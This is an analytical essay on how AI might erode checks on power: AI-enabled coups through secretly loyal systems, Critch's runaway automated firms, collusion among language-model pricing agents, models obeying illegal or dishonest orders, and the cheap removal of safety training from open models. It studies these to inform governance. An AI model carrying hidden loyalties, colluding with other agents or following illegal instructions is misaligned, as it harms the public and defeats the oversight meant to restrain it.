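Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that people would resist losing their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, leave out the social mechanisms that counter such a loss. In these scenarios, he says, feedback loops only make matters worse, citizens see their influence shrinking but don't organise, and every country ends up in the same place.

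Jedlička gives several reasons to expect something rougher. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. The European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that AI will probably spread through them at different speeds. Fear of what AI might become could also cause an upheaval that changes how AI develops, before any dramatic technical breakthrough. He calls this a "social singularity".

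The gradual scenarios do have a mechanism, and Jedlička doesn't claim otherwise. Firms and governments that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't. The best reply to him is that protest is also a check, so it can have the same weakness as the others. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Workers lost that fight but won better terms over the following century, largely through unions and votes, while employers still needed them. If a movement lost after AI had taken over its members' work, they might not be able to win better terms later.

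Jedlička is right that resistance makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely. People pushed back in the data-centre votes and the Hungarian election, and a country that restrains AI can be an example to others. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) also supports his point about feedback. In its simulated market, AI agents choosing freight carriers agreed with one another to an extreme degree on the first day. Whether they kept agreeing depended on how the market's prices, capacity and ratings responded, not on which models the agents used. But Jedlička concedes that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order, and that a decline could go on for a long time before anything interrupted it. His argument is therefore compatible with several checks failing together in one country.

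### Telling correlation from coincidence

Several checks will sometimes weaken in the same year by chance, so researchers first need to know how often to expect that. If four checks each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the expected number of countries with all four down at once would be about 0.02 out of roughly 195, which in practice means none. If a fifth of each check's failures came from a cause that disables all four (a β of 0.2), the expected number would be about four. But a civil war or a depression makes every check in a country more likely to fail, whether or not AI is involved, so researchers need to compare countries in similar circumstances.

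Checks can also move together because they are responding to the same facts. If courts and newspapers both stop criticising a ministry, its conduct may have improved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) shows how to account for this. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but that was because both had moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for this, he found no significant influence from the models. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence, and the forecasters were unusually good.

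Knowing how often each pair of checks fails together is not enough to determine how often all of them do, as Chen proved for language models. Suppose three checks each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent checks would. All three might never fail together, or they might all fail together a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore need to count the cases that got past every check.

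The most convincing evidence would come from changing the shared dependence and nothing else. When Anthropic shut off two models for everyone in June 2026, an observer could in principle have recorded which agencies, auditors and newsrooms slowed down on the same day. A government audit office could run a more direct test by planting the same errors in files sent to several oversight bodies, some sharing one model and others each using a different one. If the bodies that share a model miss errors in the same files more often than the others, even though each body is equally accurate, the shared model is the likely reason.

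## Would institutions run by AI check one another on people's behalf?

Two oversight bodies that use different AI models could catch each other's errors and still do nothing for the public. A check that protects people usually has three properties. Independence means the institution being checked can't give the checker orders or cut off its money. Rivalry means the checker gains something by exposing or blocking that institution. Representation means the people the checker affects can punish it for ignoring them, by voting it out, no longer paying it or no longer working for it.

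Judges in neighbouring towns are independent but have no reason to oppose one another. A company's two brands of soap compete for customers but aren't independent. When a local newspaper funded by its readers investigates the mayor, it combines independence, rivalry and representation. Rivalry can also work without representation, and Madison considered representation the main control on government.

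### Rivals who ignored everyone else

In 1215 rebel barons forced King John of England to accept Magna Carta. One clause allowed a council of 25 barons to seize his castles and lands if he broke his word, so the barons had the power and the motive to restrain him. But most of the charter's promises were to free men, and perhaps half of the English were unfree peasants. The barons did reward outsiders whose help they needed. London had opened its gates to the rebels that May, and the charter confirmed the city's liberties.

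Russia's richest businessmen checked one another in a similar way in 1997. A group led by the banker Vladimir Potanin won a large stake in the state telephone company at auction. Vladimir Gusinsky, a media owner on the losing side, turned his outlets against Potanin's friends in government. That November, a journalist on a radio station Gusinsky controlled revealed that Anatoly Chubais and other officials had each accepted $90,000 for a book from a publisher linked to Potanin's bank. Chubais lost his post as finance minister. The public learned something true and useful, but millions of Russians were waiting months for their wages, and neither camp had much reason to fight about that. A year earlier, when a Communist victory threatened all of them, the same businessmen had joined forces to re-elect President Yeltsin.

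In both cases the rivals served outsiders only as far as they needed their help. A baron with a robot army would not have needed London's support, so he would not have had to offer the city anything.

### Officials who refuse

Human staff can also restrain their leaders by refusing an order, leaking it or resigning, though few constitutions planned for this. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within a day. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon accepted a new prosecutor within two weeks.

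Staff often go along with bad orders too. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from welfare recipients using a calculation that had no legal basis. Government lawyers had doubted the method in 2014, and a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her superiors in 2017. The scheme still ran until 2019 and affected more than 400,000 people.

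Machines seem to refuse even less often. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate tasks to human or machine agents when cheating would pay. According to one of the researchers, in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, human agents fully obeyed blatantly dishonest instructions only 25–40% of the time. The machines usually obeyed. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but rarely ended it. Only 5% of people cheated when they did the task themselves, but requests for cheating increased when people could get a machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do.

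Some newer models refuse much more reliably than others. In tests described in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a fictional chief executive gave each model illegal instructions ten times. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, Grok 4 refused half the time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Amazon's Nova 2 never refused.

This variation is less reassuring than variation among people. A president can't be sure which colonels will refuse an unlawful order until he gives it. He could test each AI model a thousand times beforehand and buy one that obeys, and its copies would then behave much alike. That uniformity would protect the public if the model reliably refused, because a plotter could not win over a few copies with money or promises. The public's protection therefore depends heavily on who chooses the model.

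### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) develops this worry furthest. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough if the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, but every plotter had to persuade some soldiers. Forethought describes three ways AI much more capable than 2025's systems could remove the need to persuade soldiers.

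A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him, perhaps without an obvious power grab. For example, during a confrontation with a rival country, an army might rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone specifying which takes priority. After a coup, the new ruler could also use AI to replace striking workers and even the allies who had helped him.

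AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do its research to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and some of those successors might eventually run military equipment. Forethought expects auditors to find such loyalties very hard to detect.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. In the runaway progress Cotra describes, that head start could give a small group far better hackers, weapons designers and political strategists than anyone else has. Forethought thinks that if everyone had these abilities, rival groups could still check one another.

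If an agency's AI staff were loyal to its leader, the agency would lose its independence from that leader. Exclusive access to AI would remove rivalry, because nobody else would be strong enough to resist. Both would also weaken representation, because the ruler would need other people less.

Forethought's case rests on reasoning and invented scenarios, because no coup of this kind has happened. Its most doubtful step is the adoption of the loyal systems. Officers, judges and legislators would still be in their jobs while an army automated, and many would lose power by agreeing to it. Forethought accepts that they would probably examine the systems closely, but expects a war or another emergency to weaken their scrutiny. If so, human refusal would matter most before the systems are installed.

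### Competition without a purpose

Institutions run by AI could remain independent and compete fiercely without anyone staging a coup. The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software starts to manage companies better than their managers do. Firms that don't adopt it lose business, so almost all of them do, and within a few years software and robots have replaced the workers, who receive generous pensions.

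The automated firms trade mostly with one another, faster than regulators can follow. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, so competition authorities, which look for harm to consumers, have no case against them. Eventually even the firms' directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people want to shut the firms down, they depend too heavily on the firms to do it. In the end, the firms use up the farmland and drinking water that people need to live.

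Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to avoid falling behind. Both versions end the same way because competition pushes every firm in the same direction. He concludes that making one company's AI safe would not be enough, and that societies also need to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

An obvious objection is that a firm whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would not destroy the water they drink. Critch's firms do so because their real objectives are opaque products of early training that nobody fully understood. If developers solve that problem, the firms would serve their shareholders, which is less alarming, but shareholders are not representative of the public. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

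Government agencies could drift in a similar way if they competed for budgets by automating faster. The United Arab Emirates already assesses its ministers on how quickly they adopt AI agents, which rewards adoption whether or not citizens gain from it.

### AIs that police other AIs

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, hopes that rivalry among AIs could be useful to people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs and humans that would band together against any AI that tried to seize control. His model is human prehistory. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that early humans, unlike most other apes and monkeys, could restrain a bully because weapons allowed several weaker people to defeat a strong one.

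Hendrycks warns that AIs can check one another only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose the strongest system has 40 of 100 units of power. The others, with 60, can stop it if they stay together, but if one of them with 15 units joins it, the two have 55.

AIs that can cooperate against a rogue AI can also cooperate against people, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic. He therefore wants people to stay involved, but admits that they would have little to offer advanced AIs in return. He suggests designing AIs to depend on human wellbeing to function, though he expects competition to erode such designs. His proposal includes independence and rivalry, but people would have to build in representation and keep defending it. He still considers several AIs with different goals less risky than a single powerful one.

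### Do AI agents compete or cooperate?

Economists have let AI agents set prices to test whether they compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language-model agents sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that they cooperate.

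In this market, a product costs 1 to make. Two competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 each per round. A single owner of both would charge about 1.92 and earn 34 from each. If both charge 1.92 and one drops its price to 1.66, it earns 41 until its rival responds. If the rival then drops to 1.47 for good, both earn 22 in each later round. The seller that cut its price first gains 7 once and loses 12 in every later round, so a patient seller keeps its price high even without an agreement.

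The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. In 21 runs with instructions that stressed profit, their combined profits were close to a monopolist's. In another 21 runs, the instructions also mentioned that the cheaper seller usually sells more, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the experiment to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by a similar amount. This is good evidence that the written plans influenced the prices, although the researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time. The main runs used GPT-4, but they later got similar results with GPT-5.2.

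Agents that can talk to each other may go further. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

Other experiments suggest that this kind of cooperation breaks down easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar markets with versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 as sellers. They instructed patient agents to value future profits and impatient agents to value only current ones.

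| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using models of different sizes hardly mattered because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Pairing a language model with a simpler kind of learning algorithm kept prices much closer to the competitive level, only 2% to 8% above it, because the two could not interpret each other's signals.

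In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that read the full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that worked from a summary and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds drifted towards the competitive price. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions would have missed this difference. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, yet both stayed above cost.

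Two agencies that audit each other every year are like two sellers. Each could go easy on the other and expect the same in return, as human inspectors sometimes do. The experiments measured prices, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests rotating audits among several agencies instead of always pairing the same two. It also suggests a trade-off in publishing every audit, which helps citizens judge the auditors but also shows each agency who has been hard on it.

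### AI that obeys the law above its operator

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Ketan Ramakrishnan, with two colleagues, want AI agents to refuse illegal orders, which would replace some of the protection that reluctant staff provide. Their paper *Law-Following AI* (2025) contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their boss. In one of its fictional scenarios, a president orders military AI agents to kill an election opponent, and they hack his campaign bus and drive it off a bridge.

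O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. The duties would include central parts of criminal and constitutional law, but not every minor rule, and an agent could sometimes take a legal risk. The case is strongest in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. They suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent there might first have to show that it follows the law.

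Building such agents takes more than writing the rule into their instructions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives and managers' demands each led to large compliance failures, and stating the penalty could make violations more likely by turning a duty into a calculation of costs.

A law-following agent would be more independent of the person giving it orders, but it would not gain a motive to look for abuses by others. It would represent people only as well as the law does. In Hungary, most of what Orbán's party did to the courts and the press was legal, because the party had written the laws. The law can also be unclear, as the courts' split over Anthropic showed. The attorney general's resignation in 1973 mattered because the public heard about it, so agents' refusals would need to reach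 a court or a legislature, not just a log that the president controls.

### Separate models for separate branches

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, worries more generally about a single algorithm that sets its own rules, carries them out and judges the results. A parliament could, for instance, use one company's models to examine spending decisions that a ministry made with another company's.

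Using models from different companies would restore some independence, though less than the number of suppliers suggests, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Parliament would also need its own budget and contract for AI, because if the ministry paid for both, it could cancel parliament's. Separate models create rivalry only if someone in parliament wants to expose the ministry's mistakes, and they don't improve how well people are represented.

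### An AI advocate for each citizen

A personal AI advocate could read a benefit decision, explain it, find any mistakes and file an appeal. This would help people who now give up because an appeal takes too long or a lawyer costs too much. Advocates could also compare cases and find that thousands of rejected job applicants share a complaint, which the applicants could rarely discover on their own.

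The quality of an AI advocate would matter a great deal. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The advocate's independence would matter just as much, because one supplied by the welfare office, or by the company that built the office's software, would be arguing against its own supplier.

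Of the remedies considered here, personal advocates would do the most to give individuals a voice. But an advocate can use only the powers its client already has, such as the right to appeal or vote, so better appeals will not help if officials can safely ignore them.

### People who can appoint and remove

Elected politicians could appoint the people who direct each agency's AI, and other officials could have the power to dismiss them or switch the system off. This would restore representation most directly, because voters could punish someone for what the system did. It would also restore rivalry if different voters chose the different officials, because each official could then advance their career by exposing the others.

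Having people in charge does not help if they can't question the computer's output. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers because faulty accounting software showed money missing. Post Office managers, lawyers and judges handled the cases, but English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the branch managers had little access to the records that could have provided it.

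The power to remove an AI system is also useless if the agency can't function without it, as with Critch's automated firms. A government could test for this by having staff run each automated office without its AI for a few days every year. If benefit payments stop during the test, for example, the minister has less power over the system than the law suggests.

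## Could new counterweights form, or be built?

When an agency can no longer manage without its AI, the people it serves need some other body strong enough to restrain the agency. Galbraith thought such bodies tend to form on their own, because power gives the people under it a reason to organise. American industrial unions were his clearest example, but they took a long time to form and needed a lot of help.

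### Unions before and after 1935

In the chapter on countervailing power in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), Galbraith attributed the steelworkers' union more to the steel companies' power than to its organisers, John L. Lewis and Philip Murray. The companies had been powerful long before the union succeeded, though. J. P. Morgan assembled U.S. Steel in 1901, and it first signed a contract with the union in 1937. Steelworkers had a motive to organise throughout those 36 years, but they lost a national strike in 1919, much as railway workers had in 1894 and stockyard workers in 1904.

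The labour historian David Brody described the stalemate in a chapter of *Change and Continuity in Twentieth-Century America* (Braeman, Bremner and Walters, 1964). In 1933 American unions had just under three million members, about a tenth of non-farm workers, the same share as thirty years earlier. They had made almost no headway in mass-production industries such as steel and rubber, where employers were strongest.

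In July 1935 the Wagner Act made it illegal for employers to punish workers for joining a union or to run company-controlled unions. A new National Labor Relations Board could order a firm to rehire dismissed workers with back pay, and could hold a vote on whether a union would represent the workforce. Hostile employers virtually ignored the law until the Supreme Court upheld it in April 1937. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. private-sector union membership rate, 1929–2019* puts the rate at 14.2% in 1935, 15.0% in 1936 and 19.5% in 1937. By 1945 it was 33.9%.

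The Act was not the only cause. General Motors and U.S. Steel gave in to the unions a few weeks before the Court ruled. Car workers had occupied General Motors' plants, and President Roosevelt and the governor of Michigan refused to remove them by force, as earlier governments might have done. U.S. Steel was making good profits for the first time in the Depression and had a lot to lose from a strike. The steel union's lawyer later admitted that the union could not have won a vote then.

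These gains were fragile. When the economy slumped again, the car workers' union shrank to 90,000 members. The law could make a company negotiate but could not make it agree to a contract. Workers at the meatpacker Wilson complained to the board in 1938 and did not get a contract until 1943. Brody concluded that the Second World War secured the unions' position.

*Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) found that almost all the growth in American union membership came in two short periods, just after the Wagner Act and during the Second World War, when the government promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. The states that gained most from these policies had seen more strikes since at least 1914, but the early strikes generally failed. Military spending during the Korean War came without the pro-union rules and did not raise membership.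 This is good evidence that government support mattered as well as the demand for workers, though Farber and colleagues urge extreme caution in applying their results to other periods.

Galbraith also saw support for his theory in California's farm workers, who kept trying to organise because the large farms there had power over them. But Congress had left farm workers out of the Wagner Act, and they won few lasting contracts until the 1960s and 1970s. The theory seems better at predicting who will try to organise than who will succeed. Galbraith might not have minded this much, since he wrote that his analysis "legitimatizes government support to countervailing power", a line that Vance quoted against him.

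Unions also lost ground when governments stopped helping. According to the economist Richard Freeman, the share of workers in unions rose from 9.6% in 1916 to 17.4% in 1921, a period that included wartime protection for organisers, then fell to 11.5% by 1934. Domhoff, in *The Rise and Fall of Labor Unions In The U.S*, credits the Wagner Act with changing the American power structure for 50 years. By 1985, 17.9% of employees were union members, according to The Hamilton Project's *Six facts about union density in the United States* (2026), and the share has kept falling since.

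### Does AI leave enough time?

Unionising the largest American steel company took 36 years, and society may not have that long to respond to AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites a finding that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold in two years, which is how long employers ignored the Wagner Act. The trend may not last, and firms adopt AI more slowly than laboratories improve it, so that rate is closer to an upper limit on the speed of change than a forecast.

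The steelworkers could also withhold their labour. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. But she expects AI to reach a point where anyone with money can immediately turn it into labour, without persuading people to do the work. She also worries that events will move too fast for most people to understand, and that powerful people will deliberately add to the confusion. A movement that takes decades to form might then no longer gain leverage by striking.

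Some opposition to AI has formed much faster than unions did. Campaigners against data centres won nearly every local vote within about a year of the issue becoming prominent, but they used ballots and zoning powers that already existed. Unions also moved quickly once they had legal machinery. By mid-1941, the labour board had held nearly 6,000 elections and membership checks, involving almost two million workers. Getting that machinery was the slow part, which is a strong reason to build it before anyone urgently needs it.

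### Five tests

The Wagner Act suggests several tests for a deliberately built counterweight. The first is independence, which the Act protected by banning employer-controlled unions. The second is resources. The committee that organised the steelworkers received about $1.6 million in outside funding over six years, along with help from organisers paid by other unions. The third is legal standing, meaning a right that courts will enforce. A union certified by the National Labor Relations Board could lose a strike and still keep its right to bargain.

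The fourth test is speed, and the Act did badly on it, as the workers at Wilson found. The fifth is representation. Under the Act, a majority of workers chose their union and could vote it out.

The table applies these tests to the main proposals for balancing the power that AI gives to governments and large firms. The ratings are rough judgements about how each proposal would work in a democracy with functioning courts.

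| Proposal | Independence | Resources | Legal standing | Speed | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that make technology spread | strong | weak | fair | slow | weak |
| Advanced AI for legislatures and courts | fair | fair | strong | fairly fast | strong for legislatures |
| Advanced AI for opposition parties | fair | weak | fair | fairly fast | strong |
| Public computing | depends on who runs it | weak | weak | slow | fair |
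| Cheap AI expertise for citizens | weak | fair | weak | fast | strong |

### Making technology spread

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, starts his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) from economies of scale. An organisation with twice its rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, so its lead tends to grow. This used to happen more slowly because large organisations were hard to run and their know-how spread as staff changed jobs and rivals copied products. Now automation lets a company grow with fewer people to coordinate, and closed products let customers use a technology without being able to study or change it.

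To see why the leaks matter, suppose a leading firm has 200 units of resources and grows by 20% a year, while its rival has 100 and grows by 10%. If the rival can also copy a tenth of the gap each year, it gains another 10 units in the first year. The firms then have 240 and 120, and the leader remains twice as big in later years. Without copying, the leader would be almost five times as big after ten years. If automation raises the leader's growth to 30%, the rival has to copy a fifth of the gap each year to keep the lead at two to one.

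Buterin wants governments to make technology spread. He points to the European Union's rule that phones must have USB-C charging ports, and to open licences like the one that covers the Linux operating system, under which anyone who distributes a modified version must share its code. He also suggests taxing products more the more closed they are, and not at all if the company shares the technology with the world. He wants outsiders to be freer to build products that work with a dominant one without its owner's consent.

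Of the proposals in the table, this one would do the most for firms' independence, because a firm with its own copy of a technology needs nobody's permission to use it. But a firm licensed to copy an AI model would still need chips to run it. The proposal could also be slow to take effect. European officials got phone makers to agree on a common charger in 2009, and the law requiring USB-C on new phones took effect at the end of 2024. To apply the tax, someone would have to measure openness, which is hard when some models are only partly open.

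Governments have adopted parts of the idea. The EU requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask. California has long refused to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so know-how spreads more easily between companies there. A tax on closed products still seems to be only a proposal.

### AI for the people who oversee governments

A legislature could use advanced AI of its own to check a ministry's AI. Forethought recommends that developers share strong capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. This could mean giving legislators, judges and opposition parties the same models as the president's staff, at the same time.

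Legislatures have solved a similar problem before by building their own expertise, though it has not always lasted. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, after years of depending on the president's staff for budget figures. It had also set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but a new majority stopped funding it in 1995.

Opposition parties are a harder case, since the majority usually decides what they get. Britain has partly addressed this since 1975 by giving its opposition parties public money for their work in Parliament, under a formula based on seats and votes. A government could add computing power to such a formula without having to decide each year how much its opponents receive.

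Some institutions already have ordinary AI tools. In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced that it would give staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant, with up to 6,000 licences, and judges in England and Wales also have a version of it. These tools save time on summaries and letters, but they are far less capable than a system that could examine a ministry's spending model in detail. Their supplier, Microsoft, also sells to the ministries.

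A licence to use an AI model does not guarantee a legislature or court independence from the executive. In June 2026, the executive branch of the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and the company shut down its two newest models for everyone, including any legislators or judges who relied on them. A legislature could reduce this risk by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers.

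### Public computing

Universities, charities and newspapers could also use publicly funded computers. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot programme since 2024 that gives researchers access to computing, data and AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, created a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute, though building it depends on later funding. New York has gone further with Empire AI, a computing centre for a consortium of universities.

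Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced chips and cost around £225 million, or roughly $300 million. The five largest American technology companies were expected to invest about that much every four hours in 2026. A public computer of this size cannot compete to train the strongest models, but it can run open-weight models on confidential documents and test how AI systems treat different people, which may be enough for a watchdog.

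The bigger weakness is that a government agency controls access. In spring 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand research grants, including many on misinformation. A university studying the government's own AI would be unwise to depend on computers that the agency allocates. A consortium with an endowment would be a safer provider. Small groups without technical staff would also need help using the computers.

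### Does cheap expertise favour citizens?

Easier access to expertise may help citizens even without new institutions. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI narrows the gap between people who know a lot and people who don't. A patient can question a doctor, a customer can question a salesman, and a voter can check a politician's claim against the evidence and the politician's past statements. Politicians who expect such checks have less reason to make dubious claims.

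Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false, by about as much as those who used an ordinary internet search. That is reassuring about AI's accuracy but weak evidence for a shift of power, because people have had search engines for a quarter of a century and politicians still make dubious claims.

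His other example is stronger. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, looked for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and published what it found. This let a handful of volunteers check far more claims than they could have read themselves. But they relied on parliament to publish the claims, and they could only report suspicious ones, not recover the money.

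Hadshar's point about money and labour is the main reason to doubt Page's optimism. Suppose a company can spend a thousand times as much as a residents' group on a planning dispute. Today it might get only twenty times as much useful work, because good lawyers are scarce and hard to coordinate. If both sides buy AI labour instead, the company could get closer to a thousand times as much. Page could answer that a planning file contains only so many good arguments, so a first competent reading helps the residents more than a hundredth helps the company. That is probably true of disputes decided by a judge, but less so where the richer side can keep producing advertisements.

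Page's own conditions are that the AI serves its user and that competition and transparency stop the companies from slanting what it tells people. He also describes the opposite outcome, in which the same cheap labour lets a government assign an AI agent to watch each citizen.

### The danger of spreading it

The main objection to these proposals is that whatever makes AI useful to a union or a small country can also make it useful to someone who wants to kill thousands of people. Suppose N people have access to a dangerous capability, each has a probability p of trying to use it for mass harm in a given year, and defences stop a share d of the attempts. The chance of at least one successful attack that year is:

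1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^N

If p is one in a million, the results are:

| People with access | Share of attempts stopped | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.01% |
| 1 million | none | 63% |
| 1 million | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 99% | 1.0% |

Giving a million users access would be as safe as giving it to a hundred only if defences stopped 99.99% of attempts at misuse. The table leaves out the danger that one of the hundred will use the technology to take power, which they are more likely than most people to have the means to do. A country could also lose control if criminals had better AI than its police, which would push it towards the absent state.

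Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, clean indoor air and vaccines. He calls this d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, and thinks it makes a balance of power safer to pursue. Drago and Laine agree, and add that removing security threats also removes the best excuse for putting AI under central control. Threats have helped justify wider state powers before. About six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers.

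The evidence on software security is fairly encouraging. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, automated systems found 77% and fixed 61% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, at an average cost of about $152 per task. But an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Today's models are much stronger, which helps both attackers and defenders.

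Biology looks worse for defenders. In January 2020 scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and approval took until December. AI can speed up design, which was already quick, more easily than trials. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in 1995, but its earlier attempts to spread anthrax failed, partly because its members lacked the skill. Better AI could give similar groups some of that skill.

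Open-weight models make the problem harder because nobody can take them back. In 2025 Anthropic found a Chinese state-backed group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations and shut down the group's accounts. It could not have done this if the group had been running its own copy of an open-weight model. Researchers showed in 2023 that they could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. However, a 2025 experiment found that leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data made the knowledge much harder to put back, although a user could still supply it in a prompt. In 2024 the US Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting open models, but models were much weaker then.

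Investors and companies have started to act on the defensive idea. Buterin's earlier writing inspired the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's decision to give selected partners early access to Mythos follows the same idea. Early access protects the selected organisations, but a rural hospital or small opposition party that isn't selected has to wait.
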